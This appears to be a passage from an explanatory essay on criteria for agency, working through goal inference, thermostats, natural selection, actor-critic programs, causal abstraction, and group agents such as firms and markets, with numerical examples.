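Jørgensen and colleagues' condition for a non-trivial agent deals with part of this problem. There must be two settings of the other rules, c and c′, for which

P_c(action | observations) ≠ P_c′(action | observations).

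The mouse that heads for the cheese goes right with probability 0.9 in one setting and 0.1 in the other, so it meets the condition. If we record only whether it moved, the probability of moving is 1 in both settings, and the same mouse fails the condition. The condition also does not rule out any goals, since a mouse that meets it is still a non-trivial agent for the constant utility function.

### Goals and irrationality

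Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty goes beyond constant utility functions. They consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy and wants to work out the person's goal, expressed as a reward function. The observer also needs a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A goal and a planner fit if together they produce the observed policy.

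Any goal whatsoever fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy regardless of the goal. A mouse that always heads for the cheese could have any of these combinations:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| To get the cheese | Picks the best action |
| To avoid the cheese | Picks the worst action |
| To act exactly as it does | Picks the best action |
| None | Heads for the cheese regardless of its goal |

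The last row describes a device, although Armstrong and Mindermann don't use that term. Watching the mouse in more environments doesn't distinguish the four combinations, because they all predict the same behaviour everywhere. Moving the cheese doesn't help either, because the causal test would label the cheese a utility both for a mouse that wants it and for one that hates it but always chooses badly.

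Preferring the simplest combination of goal and planner that fits the policy can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the planner. Suppose the simplest combination takes 1,000 bits. Running its planner on its goal gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into "wants to act exactly as it does" or "wants nothing and follows this policy". If those instructions take 50 bits, these strange combinations are at most 50 bits longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds even fewer bits.

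They also argue that a sensible account of a human being is much longer than these strange ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to include the strength of this bias in each case. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's can change with the order of the questions. Choosing an account therefore adds information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments.

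The conjecture seems plausible for humans but may not hold for simpler systems. For a program that plays a simple game perfectly, "wants to win and picks the best move" may be the shortest description. If "wants to play exactly these moves" is 50 bits longer, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives the first description 2^50 times as much weight. But "wants to lose and picks the worst move" is about as short as the first description, so the prior still doesn't determine what the program wants.

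The Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues excludes most of these combinations by fixing the planner, but it does not exclude this one when there are only two options. If a mouse heads for the cheese on k of T trials, the probability of that record is 1/((T + 1) × C(T, k)) whether the mouse is assumed to want the cheese or to want to avoid it. The two hypotheses tie because the test averages over all error rates up to 1, and a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese but always errs behaves just like one that wants it and never errs. Limiting the error rate to at most one half would remove the tie.

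Armstrong and Mindermann would call that limit a normative assumption, because it says what counts as roughly rational and no observation of the mouse could establish it. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Without any such assumptions, a helper can't safely act on an inferred goal. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some goal that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

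### Arbitrary or only relative?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalizes from problems like these. It gives four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and pursuing that goal adaptively. It argues that an observer has to make a separate, arbitrary choice before checking each one.

It illustrates the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, who noted that a stick in someone's hand may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it. Where we draw the boundary can change a test's result. Suppose a mouse always heads for cheese that it can see, but its feet sometimes slip, so it reaches the cheese only 75 per cent of the time. If we count the feet as part of the mouse's surroundings, its action is the direction it chooses, and its MEG is 0.69 nats. If we count the feet as part of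 the mouse, its action is the movement it makes, and its MEG is 0.13 nats.

The second condition is meant to separate a bird flapping its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Its result depends on which causal variables the observer includes, a point the paper takes from Kenton and colleagues. The paper also notes that we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, since one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

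Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes the observer counts. The clockwork mouse that follows the smell of cheese is adaptive if any change of action is enough, but not if its policy has to change.

These examples show that an observer has to choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. For two of the conditions, the paper claims only that two frames give different answers in some cases. This leaves open whether a falling stone would count as an agent in any reasonable frame. The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

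Velocity also depends on the frame of reference, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train, and the train moves at 30 metres per second relative to the track, the passenger moves at 31 metres per second relative to the track. Both of the passenger's speeds are correct, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one into the other.

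Priors work in much the same way. Observers who start from different odds can convert each other's posteriors, because they agree that the ten steps multiply the odds by 6.5. With coarse-graining, the conversion works in only one direction. We can work out whether the mouse moved from a record of its left and right moves, but we can't recover the direction from a record of whether it moved, which is a reason to trust the detailed record when the two disagree. Nobody has given a general rule for converting verdicts between different boundaries or standards of adaptation, so the comparison with velocity is only partly justified.

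A better reason to reject "arbitrary" is that some frames predict better than others. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* itself suggests that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Suppose one observer thinks the mouse wants cheese, while another leaves the cheese out of the model and thinks the mouse wants to be on the right. Both expect it to act on its goal nine times in ten, so they make the same predictions while the cheese is on the right. Then someone moves the cheese to the left, and the mouse goes left in nine of the next ten trials. The first observer's model gives this record a probability 9^8 (about 43 million) times as high as the second's does.

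Observers who judge explanations by how well they predict still have to agree on what to predict. Someone who records only whether the mouse moved will predict its moving or staying still perfectly, but can only guess which square it will be in. Orseau and colleagues say that whether to treat a system as an agent depends partly on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation. Someone who could quickly calculate the mouse's path from physics would have little need to consider its goals.

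Prediction also cannot separate the four combinations of goal and planner, because they all imply the same behaviour from the mouse in every situation. One of the four describes the mouse as a device, so even an observer with perfect knowledge of its behaviour could describe it as either an agent or a device. The two kinds of description differ in how much the observer has to know before using them. Someone who has seen the mouse in a few mazes and concludes that it wants cheese can predict its route through a new one, while the device description has to specify in advance what the mouse would do there.

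## Thermostats and natural selection

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and natural selection adapts organisms to their environments. Neither shows any sign of thought, and the tests give conflicting results on whether each is an agent.

### The thermostat's record

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. One is that it starts heating if the room is below the set temperature, and the other is that it makes sure the room stays close to that temperature.

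Their formulas can give the same result. Suppose a thermostat reads only "cold" or "warm" and can only switch a heater on or off. It could follow four fixed rules, each the best policy for a different goal.

| Rule | Goal |
|---|---|
| On when cold, off when warm | Stay near the set temperature |
| Always on | Get as hot as possible |
| Always off | Get as cold as possible |
| Off when cold, on when warm | Get away from the set temperature |

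If we weight all the rules equally and all the goals equally, and allow the same error rates for both, then each rule gives any record the same probability as its corresponding goal, so the odds stay even however long we watch.

A small change to the device model upsets this balance. Suppose a faultless thermostat takes 100 readings, half of them cold and half warm. If the device model has a separate error rate for each kind of reading, as in the gridworld experiments, the device mixture gives the record a probability of 1/51 × 1/51 = 1/2,601. The agent mixture gives it 1/202, because two of the four goals fit the record, the right one with no errors and its opposite with an error on every reading. The odds are about 13 to 1 in favour of an agent, but only because the device model has two unknown error rates and the agent model has one.

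The case for the agent description would be stronger if the controller responded to more inputs. Suppose it also registers whether the sun is shining, a window is open, anyone is at home and electricity is cheap. It then has 32 possible combinations of readings and could follow any of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) fixed rules, while the goal "keep the room comfortable at the lowest cost" still takes one line to state.

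### Rewiring the heater

Kenton and colleagues consider what would happen if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so the room would get colder and the heater would keep running. Because the thermostat wouldn't change its rule, it is not an agent by their definition.

A thermostat behaves differently in a draughty room, but only its output changes. Suppose the heater adds 3 degrees an hour while it is on and the room loses 1 degree an hour all the time. To keep the temperature steady, the heater has to run for a third of the time, or 8 hours a day. If a draught doubles the heat loss, it has to run for 16 hours a day. In both cases the thermostat switches the heater on at every cold reading and off at every warm one, but the draughty room produces more cold readings.

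An experimenter who recorded the hours of heating but not the temperature readings might think that the thermostat had changed its policy. Disconnecting the heater would reveal the mistake, because the thermostat would still switch on whenever the room got cold, even though this no longer affected the temperature. Under the causal test, its response would therefore not be goal-directed.

A controller that learned whether its machine heats or cools the room would pass the test. Suppose it keeps an estimate of how much running the machine for an hour changes the temperature. It runs the machine when the room is cold if the estimate is positive, and when the room is warm if the estimate is negative. After each hour of running the machine, it sets the new estimate to nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the change it just measured.

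The estimate starts at +2 degrees. Then someone rewires the heater so that running it for an hour lowers the temperature by 2 degrees. The estimate falls to 1.6 after one hour, 1.24 after two and −0.09 after seven. By then the room is 14 degrees colder, but the controller now leaves the heater off when the room is cold and runs it when the room is hot. A tester who stopped after six hours would have classed the controller with the ordinary thermostat.

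This controller arguably has a fixed rule too, since the formula for updating the estimate never changes. Whether Kenton and colleagues would count its rule as fixed would depend on how long a trial lasts. If each trial lasts an hour, the estimate changes between trials, and the controller's policy changes with it. If each trial lasts a month, the whole correction happens within one trial and looks like part of a single, more complicated rule.

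### What the thermostat's states could mean

Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent asks whether we can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs for which its actions are optimal. An ordinary thermostat can pass. Suppose we attribute the following decision problem to it:

- The room is either cold or warm in any hour, and the sensor is never wrong.
- If the heater is on, the room will be warm in the next hour.
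- If the heater is off, a cold room stays cold and a warm room turns cold half the time.
- A warm hour is worth 1, an hour of heating costs 0.6, and each hour counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

The next table gives the total expected value of each action, assuming that the thermostat follows its usual rule afterwards.

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold room | 3.93 | 3.54 |
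| Warm room | 4.93 | 5.03 |

The thermostat's usual rule is optimal because heating is better than not heating in a cold room and worse in a warm one. Its two states represent certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm, and these beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Together, the thermostat and this problem therefore meet Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent.

The thermostat still passes this test with a faulty sensor or a rewired heater, because we can attribute false beliefs to it, as we did to the smell-following mouse. It fails the causal test, and on the Bayesian test the agent and mechanism hypotheses can be exactly tied.

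### Two candidates in evolution

In evolution, either natural selection or an organism it has shaped could be considered an agent. In his review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson credits the book's author, the philosopher Samir Okasha, with separating these two ideas. In what Okasha calls type 1 thinking, biologists treat an evolved organism as an agent, for example when they describe a cactus's spines as its strategy for surviving among animals that eat it. Type 2 thinking treats natural selection itself as the agent, as in talk of Mother Nature choosing the best traits. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified and type 2 often misleading.

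Part of the case for both comes from a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fitness here means success in surviving and reproducing. The theorem equates the increase in average fitness due to natural selection with the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness because of their genes. A variance can't be negative, so selection never directly lowers average fitness.

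Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, takes the theorem to show what adaptations are for. Because selection favours fitter individuals, organisms come to look as though they were designed to maximise their fitness. They need not be perfect, he argues, since we can tell what even a broken watch is for. Biologists use the idea to work out what an optimal organism would be like and then compare it with the real one. Gardner says that when the two differ markedly, the biologists have usually missed something about how the organism lives. This is a strong argument for type 1 thinking by Dennett's standard, because it concerns successful prediction.

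The biologist Alan Grafen looked for a more formal connection in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002), which matched models of how gene frequencies change with models of an individual that maximises something. The Price equation separates the change due to selection from the change that occurs between parents and offspring. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen stresses that biologists' idea of fitness maximisation differs from the idea of a population climbing towards the highest point of some function.

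### A goal that moves

Fisher's theorem doesn't imply that average fitness will rise. Gardner gives an example in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads. Suppose, for instance, that a share p of the population is selfish. A selfless individual leaves 2 − p offspring, and a selfish one leaves 10 per cent more, or 1.1 × (2 − p).

When half the population is selfish, selfish individuals leave 1.65 offspring and the others leave 1.5, so the average is 1.575. One generation of selection raises the selfish share to 52.4 per cent. If nothing else changed, this would raise the average by 0.0036, which is the part the theorem describes. But the extra selfishness lowers everyone's fitness, which reduces the average by 0.0251, so the net fall is 0.0215. Selection continues in the same direction until the average has dropped from nearly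 2 to about 1.1.

Biologists call this frequency dependence, because a type's fitness depends on how common the types are. It rules out average fitness as the general goal of natural selection. Gardner accepts this but argues that an individual's fitness still predicts the direction in which the population will change. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, finds it implausible that selection of this kind maximises any quantity closely related to fitness.

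The goal attributed to an individual also needs adjusting when relatives interact. Suppose an act leaves an individual with 1 fewer offspring and gives its sister 3 more, and that their relatedness is one half. Selection favours the act because 3 × ½ is more than 1, even though the act lowers the individual's own fitness. Gardner therefore says that such organisms appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. The correction is reasonable, but biologists had to look at how selection works before they knew which goal to attribute.

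We could instead say that the goal of selection is to make whichever type is fitter at the moment more common. This fits the selfishness example, but it does little more than restate the rule that selection multiplies each type's share by its relative fitness. As with the thermostat, the goal is no simpler than the rule.

Attributing a goal to natural selection would be more useful if selection could look ahead. Suppose two mutations together raise fitness by 20 per cent, but either one alone lowers it by 10 per cent. A planner would accept the temporary loss. Natural selection tends to remove each mutation before the other arrives, although a small population may acquire both by luck. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of Okasha's book, makes a related point about the popular picture of a population climbing a hill of fitness. Populations climb only under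 particular conditions, and even then they don't usually take the steepest route, so comparing selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that no general theory shows that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to justify the assumption with evidence. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that type 2 thinking is probably more harmful than useful, though he notes that Hannah Rubin has defended it. Veit also reports that Gardner claimed Fisher's theorem identifies the individual as the agent and fitness as its agenda, and that Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha seems to be right about the theorem, which is an equation about variance and has no agent in it. But Gardner's better argument, that treating organisms as maximisers leads to good predictions, doesn't depend on the theorem.

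Okasha allows type 1 thinking only where an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal. Wilson objects that unity of purpose is a matter of degree. In red fire ants, workers with two different versions of a gene kill queens that have two copies of the same version. We could describe one version of the gene as eliminating its rival, or we could describe the ants as attacking queens that smell wrong. Wilson sees nothing that forces us to choose the first description over the second.

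### Spines without herbivores

The causal test can reverse Okasha's preference. Suppose an experimenter permanently removes the animals that eat a cactus. Spines are now a burden to the plant and bring no benefit. The cactus will keep growing them, just as the thermostat kept calling for heat, so it fails the test. In a population of cacti, however, plants with fewer spines will leave more offspring, so spines will become rarer over the generations. If spines had no effect on reproduction, selection would not change them. The population therefore seems to pass, with its mix of traits as the policy and reproduction as the utility.

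To identify an agent, Okasha asks whether the idea of a goal helps to explain an organism's traits. The goal of protection clearly helps to explain a cactus's spines. Kenton and colleagues instead ask what would change if a trait had different effects. A mouse can pass both tests because it learns during its own life.

Selection passes the causal test only in a weak sense. The test's correctness theorem requires the best response to every change, and a population that can't get past two harmful mutations doesn't produce that response. A population of identical plants wouldn't respond at all until a mutation appeared, since selection needs inherited differences to act on.

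### How long to wait

Suppose 1 per cent of the cacti have a variant with fewer spines, and that without herbivores these plants leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others. Their odds against the rest start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after n generations

p / (1 − p) = 1.1^n / 99,

where p is the variant's share of the population.

| Generations | Share with the variant |
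|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 96 | 99% |

A tester who examines 100 plants after ten generations will probably find nothing unusual, but after 96 generations almost the whole population will have changed. That takes two days for bacteria that divide every half hour and 2,400 years for humans, at 25 years per generation. If the advantage were 1 per cent instead of 10, the change would take about 920 generations to reach 99 per cent of the population.

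In Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the tester measures a policy after any learning has converged. This is sensible for a mouse in a corridor, but it is hard to know when a population has finished adapting. The variant's share rises by 0.1 percentage points in the first generation, by 2.4 points when it is near one half, and by 0.1 again at the end. A tester who waited for the population to stop changing noticeably might measure it at the start, before it had adapted.

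Larger samples help somewhat. With 1,000 plants at each time, the rise from 1 to 2.6 per cent would be about 2.6 standard errors, enough to suggest a response. But it wouldn't show how far the variant would eventually spread. If selection were frequency-dependent, the variant might lose its advantage at 5 per cent and never become common.

The environment may also change before the population settles. If the herbivores returned every ten generations and exactly reversed the advantage, the variant's share would keep moving between 1 and 2.6 per cent. Selection would respond throughout, but there would be no settled policy to measure.

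### Counting the maker

Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they defend it because simple agents often "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

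This explains why the thermostat switches on in the cold and not in the heat. A thermostat wired at random would be equally likely to do the opposite. In the same way, we can explain a spinal reflex by what it did for our ancestors, although the reflex can't change itself.

Too many things pass the test once we include their makers. If a plumber picks a rock because it fits a pipe, and would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass. An identical rock that rolled into the pipe by accident fails, so the difference in results comes from the plumber.

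Including the maker can also change which goal the test identifies. A thermostat company may care about the temperature of people's rooms only because comfortable customers buy thermostats. If customers began to choose thermostats by their looks, the company might stop improving the temperature control. The causal test would then label sales as the company's utility and room temperature as a means to it, even if the most natural goal to attribute to the thermostat alone is staying near the set temperature.

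"The creation process would adapt" can also mean either that this thermostat would have been different if its designers had known about the heater, or that the designers will make later thermostats differently. To check the first claim, we would have to ask the designers or repeat the design work, because no experiment on the finished thermostat can test it. We can check the second by waiting. If the company has closed, the first claim may still be true, but the second is false. The same goes for the spines of an extinct cactus. With a living population, a biologist can remove the herbivores and see whether later generations grow different spines.

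Which claim matters depends on what we want to predict. If someone rewires the heater tonight, the thermostat will make a cold house colder until morning, whatever its designers would have done. But to predict which thermostats shops will sell in ten years, when most heaters may work differently, we have to take the designers into account.

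## Markets, companies and other groups

A thermostat's designers usually work for a company, and we could treat the company as the agent instead of the designers. People often talk this way, saying that a firm is pursuing a strategy or that one country wants something from another. But a company consists of people with their own jobs and aims, most of whom would count as agents individually, so we need to know when several agents together also count as one.

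### An actor and its critic

This question arises in a simple form in a common kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor always takes the action with the highest prediction. Training adjusts the critic only to make its predictions more accurate. The program as a whole seems to pursue reward, although neither part does.

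Suppose the program decides whether to water a houseplant. The soil will be moist with probability 0.7 if it waters the plant and 0.2 if it doesn't. The program gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the soil is moist and 0.1 if it is dry. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for watering and 0.26 for not watering, so the actor waters the plant. If a cactus replaces the houseplant and the two reward probabilities swap, the predictions become 0.34 for watering and 0.74 for not watering, so the actor stops watering.

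But the actor responds only to the critic. If an experimenter froze the critic's predictions before bringing in the cactus, the actor would keep watering. Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure changes one rule at a time and holds the others fixed, so it finds two agents. The actor's decision is the action, and its utility is the critic's prediction for that action. The critic's decision is its set of predictions, and its utility rises as the prediction gets closer to the actual reward.

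The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had used programs like this to question whether causal diagrams reliably show what a system is trying to influence. One can draw a plausible diagram in which the critic is the only agent, but the usual analysis then implies that the program isn't trying to influence the soil or the reward, which is clearly wrong. The procedure avoids this mistake by finding both agents, but the usual analysis can't be applied to the resulting diagram because it works only for diagrams with a single agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore also drew a coarser diagram, which leaves out the critic and shows one agent choosing actions to get reward. This diagram gives the right answer, but they didn't prove that leaving out the critic was legitimate.

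### When one agent can stand in for several

Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the proof, using a method called causal abstraction. It checks whether a simple causal model gives the same answers as a detailed one. It requires two translations, one from the values of the detailed variables to the values of the simple ones, and one from interventions in the detailed model to interventions in the simple one. There are then two ways to predict what an intervention will do:

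- carry it out in the detailed model and summarise the result;
- translate it first and carry it out in the simple model.

The simple model is a valid abstraction if both ways give the same probabilities when nobody intervenes and for every intervention that has a translation.

In the detailed model of our program, introducing the cactus changes the critic's predictions to 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor stops watering. In the simple model, a single agent that seeks reward compares the same two numbers and also stops. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the models agree in this way for any probabilities of moist soil and reward.

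The single-agent model can't replace the pair for every purpose, because it has nothing that corresponds to the critic. If someone tampered with the critic to make it predict 0.9 for watering, the program would water the cactus, but the single-agent model can't represent that intervention.

The proof also assumes that the critic's predictions are right for both actions, although the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the actor never waters the houseplant and the critic wrongly predicts a reward of 0 for watering. This error doesn't lower the critic's utility, and the actor has no reason to try watering. The program keeps getting an average reward of 0.26 when it could get 0.66, even though each part is doing as well as it can given what the other does. The program behaves like a single reward-seeking agent only if it has tried both actions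 often enough to correct the critic.

Jørgensen and colleagues' result that a coarse model can't create an agent where the detailed model has none also applies to groups. Clockwork mice that always go right never change their rules, so a herd of them isn't a non-trivial agent, as long as the coarse model meets the result's conditions. One condition is that we can carry out each of its interventions in the detailed model. The herd could still adapt if someone kept removing the mice that missed the cheese, because the rule for which mice belong to it would then respond to where the cheese is. The converse of the result doesn't hold, since a group of adaptive members may or may not form an agent.

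### Five countries vote on pollution

To see how a group's way of making decisions affects the answer, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person.

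The citizens of each country vote on its pollution level under one of three rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, they report their preferences and the country picks the level with the highest total utility, with payments that give everyone a reason to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

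Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the equilibrium, in which no voter can gain by voting differently. They then lowered the parameter *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculated the equilibrium. In the simple model, each country is one agent whose utility has the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes how to translate the citizens' new preferences into new preferences for the countries. The researchers tested the network on another 500 sets and compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the changes. For the random dictator, the baseline was the average over many draws.

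| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the first rule, the simple model is correct by construction. The citizens' utilities add up to a formula of the same form, so each country maximises the kind of utility the model assumes. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation.

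The random dictator's large error comes mostly from the random choice of citizen. Suppose a country's three citizens prefer pollution levels of 10, 20 and 60. Predicting the average, 30, gives errors of 20, 10 and 30, or 20 on average. If a campaign lowers everyone's preference by 3, a model that accounts for this perfectly will still be off by 20 on average. Yet once the dictator is drawn, the country consistently pursues that person's goal. Its choices can therefore have a goal even though the large error shows that no single fixed goal predicts them well.

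Median voting is the most interesting case, because nothing guarantees that the simple model will work. But its low error is weaker evidence than it seems. A country with utility Aq − Bq² − DQ² does best by choosing

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q,

so for any set of five pollution levels, we can find values of A that make every country's level its best choice. The network considers the changes to all 1,000 citizens each time it sets these values. It could therefore fit almost any regular relationship between citizens' preferences and pollution, whether or not the countries behave like agents. A stricter test would let each country's goal depend only on its own citizens and then predict its response to changes abroad. It would also need a better baseline, such as a network that predicts pollution directly, without any agents.

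Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. It shows that the same citizens may be easy or hard to describe as one agent, depending on how they vote. But it can't show that any real country is an agent, because the researchers chose the citizens' utilities and assumed that votes reach an equilibrium.

### A shared goal is not enough

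The actor and critic can count as one agent although they have different goals. Separate agents can also share a goal, and the procedure of Kenton and colleagues can wrongly treat them as one. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a human and a robot who each make two decisions. The human knows their own preferences, while the robot can only watch what the human does. Both have the same utility, which depends on the human's preferences. The procedure groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it assigns all four to a single agent.

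This breaks the first assumption of the correctness theorem, that different agents' decisions and utilities form separate groups. Kenton and colleagues think the procedure still finds the right arrows between the rules and goes wrong only when it assigns decisions to agents. They suggest a later version might look for decision rules that depend on each other in a circle, which shouldn't happen within one agent that remembers enough of its earlier decisions.

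The mistake could matter in practice, because someone who saw only one agent in the diagram might not think to ask whether the robot had understood the human. For example, if the human points at the kettle to ask for tea, the robot may bring coffee.

Abstraction can keep such a pair separate. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents with the same utility each choose between two options. The agents could be a human and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They gain 1 if both head for the narrow door, 2 if both head for the wide door, and nothing if they head for different doors.

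A single agent controlling both ends of the table would always use the wide door. But if the human expects the robot to head for the narrow door, and the robot expects the same of the human, neither can do better by changing direction alone. The detailed model therefore has two possible outcomes, while the simple model has only one, so the simple model is not a valid abstraction of it.

The result changes if each chooses assuming the other will adapt, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Both then head for the wide door, and the pair can count as one agent. Its goal is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on how each member expects the other to respond.

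### A firm that sets its price

A more familiar example is a firm that makes lamps for £10 each and sells 100 − 2p of them a week at a price of £p. Its weekly profit is (p − 10)(100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of £30. The table compares this firm with one that maximises revenue and one that sets its price by adding £20 to the cost of a lamp. In the first intervention, customers become more sensitive to price and buy 100 − 2.5p lamps a week. In the second, the cost of a lamp rises to £14.

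| Firm | Original price | Customers more sensitive | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | £30 | £25 | £32 |
| Maximises revenue | £25 | £20 | £25 |
| Adds £20 to its costs | £30 | £30 | £34 |

The third firm charges the same as the first until conditions change. It keeps its rule even when customers leave, so it fails the causal test as the thermostat does. The other two firms pass, and the change in costs shows which of them seeks profit.

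All of this treats the firm as a single decision-maker. But a sales manager whose bonus depends on revenue may set the price, while the shareholders want profit. The firm will then behave like one that maximises revenue until someone changes the bonus scheme. A model with only one agent can't predict the effect of that change, just as it couldn't predict the effect of tampering with the critic.

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to have beliefs or similar representational states, desires or preferences, and the capacity to act on them. A firm's sales forecast could count as a belief and its profit target as a desire, and its staff act on both.

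In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' idea of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. He argues that we have provisional grounds to regard a group as a real agent if we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one. A group can qualify even if its members disagree, but the pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, because we can explain what they do by looking at the individuals.

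Disagreement makes it harder for a group to have consistent beliefs, a problem List and Pettit have studied closely. Suppose three directors agree that the firm should raise its price only if demand will hold up and its rivals will raise their prices too.

| | Demand will hold up | Rivals will follow | Raise the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
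| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for raising the price and rejects the conclusion. The board could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and accepting whatever follows, which would raise the price. But the second director, who opposes the rise, could prevent it by voting that demand won't hold up. The firm's official forecast would then be consistent with its price, even though two of the three directors privately disagreed with the forecast. Someone who used the forecast to predict the firm's next decision might be badly wrong, because the same director might vote differently when deciding something else.

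### Buyers, sellers and the market

A market is a harder case because its members don't claim to act together. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a market of buyers and sellers might seem to be one agent, although its members have different objectives.

Even if all the consumers in a country are perfectly rational, as a group they may not behave like a single consumer, although economists often describe them that way. Suppose Anna and Ben each have £12 to spend on bread and juice. Anna buys six loaves first and spends the rest on juice, while Ben buys six bottles of juice first and spends the rest on bread.

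| | Bread £2, juice £1 | Bread £1, juice £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 loaves, 0 bottles | 6 loaves, 3 bottles |
| Ben | 3 loaves, 6 bottles | 0 loaves, 6 bottles |
| Together | 9 loaves, 6 bottles | 6 loaves, 9 bottles |

Each of them has a clear order of priorities, but together they buy more bread when it is expensive than when it is cheap, and the same is true of juice. At either set of prices, they spend £24 when the other basket would have cost £21. A single shopper who made these choices, and always had a use for another £3, would have to prefer each basket to the other.

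The economist William Gorman showed in 1953 that ruling out such problems, however incomes are distributed, requires everyone to spend an extra pound in the same way at any given prices, whether they are rich or poor. Anna and Ben don't meet this condition, since at the first set of prices Anna would spend the extra pound on juice and Ben would spend it on bread. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied economies in which people trade what they own. They showed that individual rationality places almost no restriction on how total demand responds to prices, provided there are at least as many people as goods. We therefore can't infer that a group behaves like a rational consumer from the fact that its members do.

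When Gorman's condition holds, a whole market can look like an agent. Suppose many competing firms can make lamps for £20 each, and at a price of £p people buy 100 − p lamps a day, whatever their incomes. Competition brings the price down to £20, so people buy 80 lamps. A single agent that wanted the largest total gain for buyers and sellers would choose the same number, because the 80th lamp is worth about £20 to its buyer and later ones are worth less than they cost to make. If the cost rises to £40, people buy 60 lamps, which is again the number the agent would choose. In a model that contained only the number of lamps and the total gain, the causal test would label the number a decision and the gain a utility, although no buyer or seller is trying to maximise the total gain.

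List's criterion gives a different answer, because the buyers' and sellers' choices already explain why the market settles on 80 lamps. But a detailed enough account of a firm's directors and staff might explain the firm's behaviour too. So whether we need to treat a group as an agent depends partly on how much we know about its members.

Further interventions show what the market's apparent goal includes. If each lamp does £20 of damage to people who neither buy nor sell lamps, an agent that cared about everyone would cut sales to 60, while the market stays at 80. We could still describe the market as an agent that cares only about buyers and sellers, but this description fails if the firms merge. The new firm would earn most by charging £60 and selling 40 lamps, which reduces the total gain from £3,200 to £2,400 a day. An agent that wanted the largest total gain would keep selling 80.

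## Trained policies: is the network the agent, or its training?

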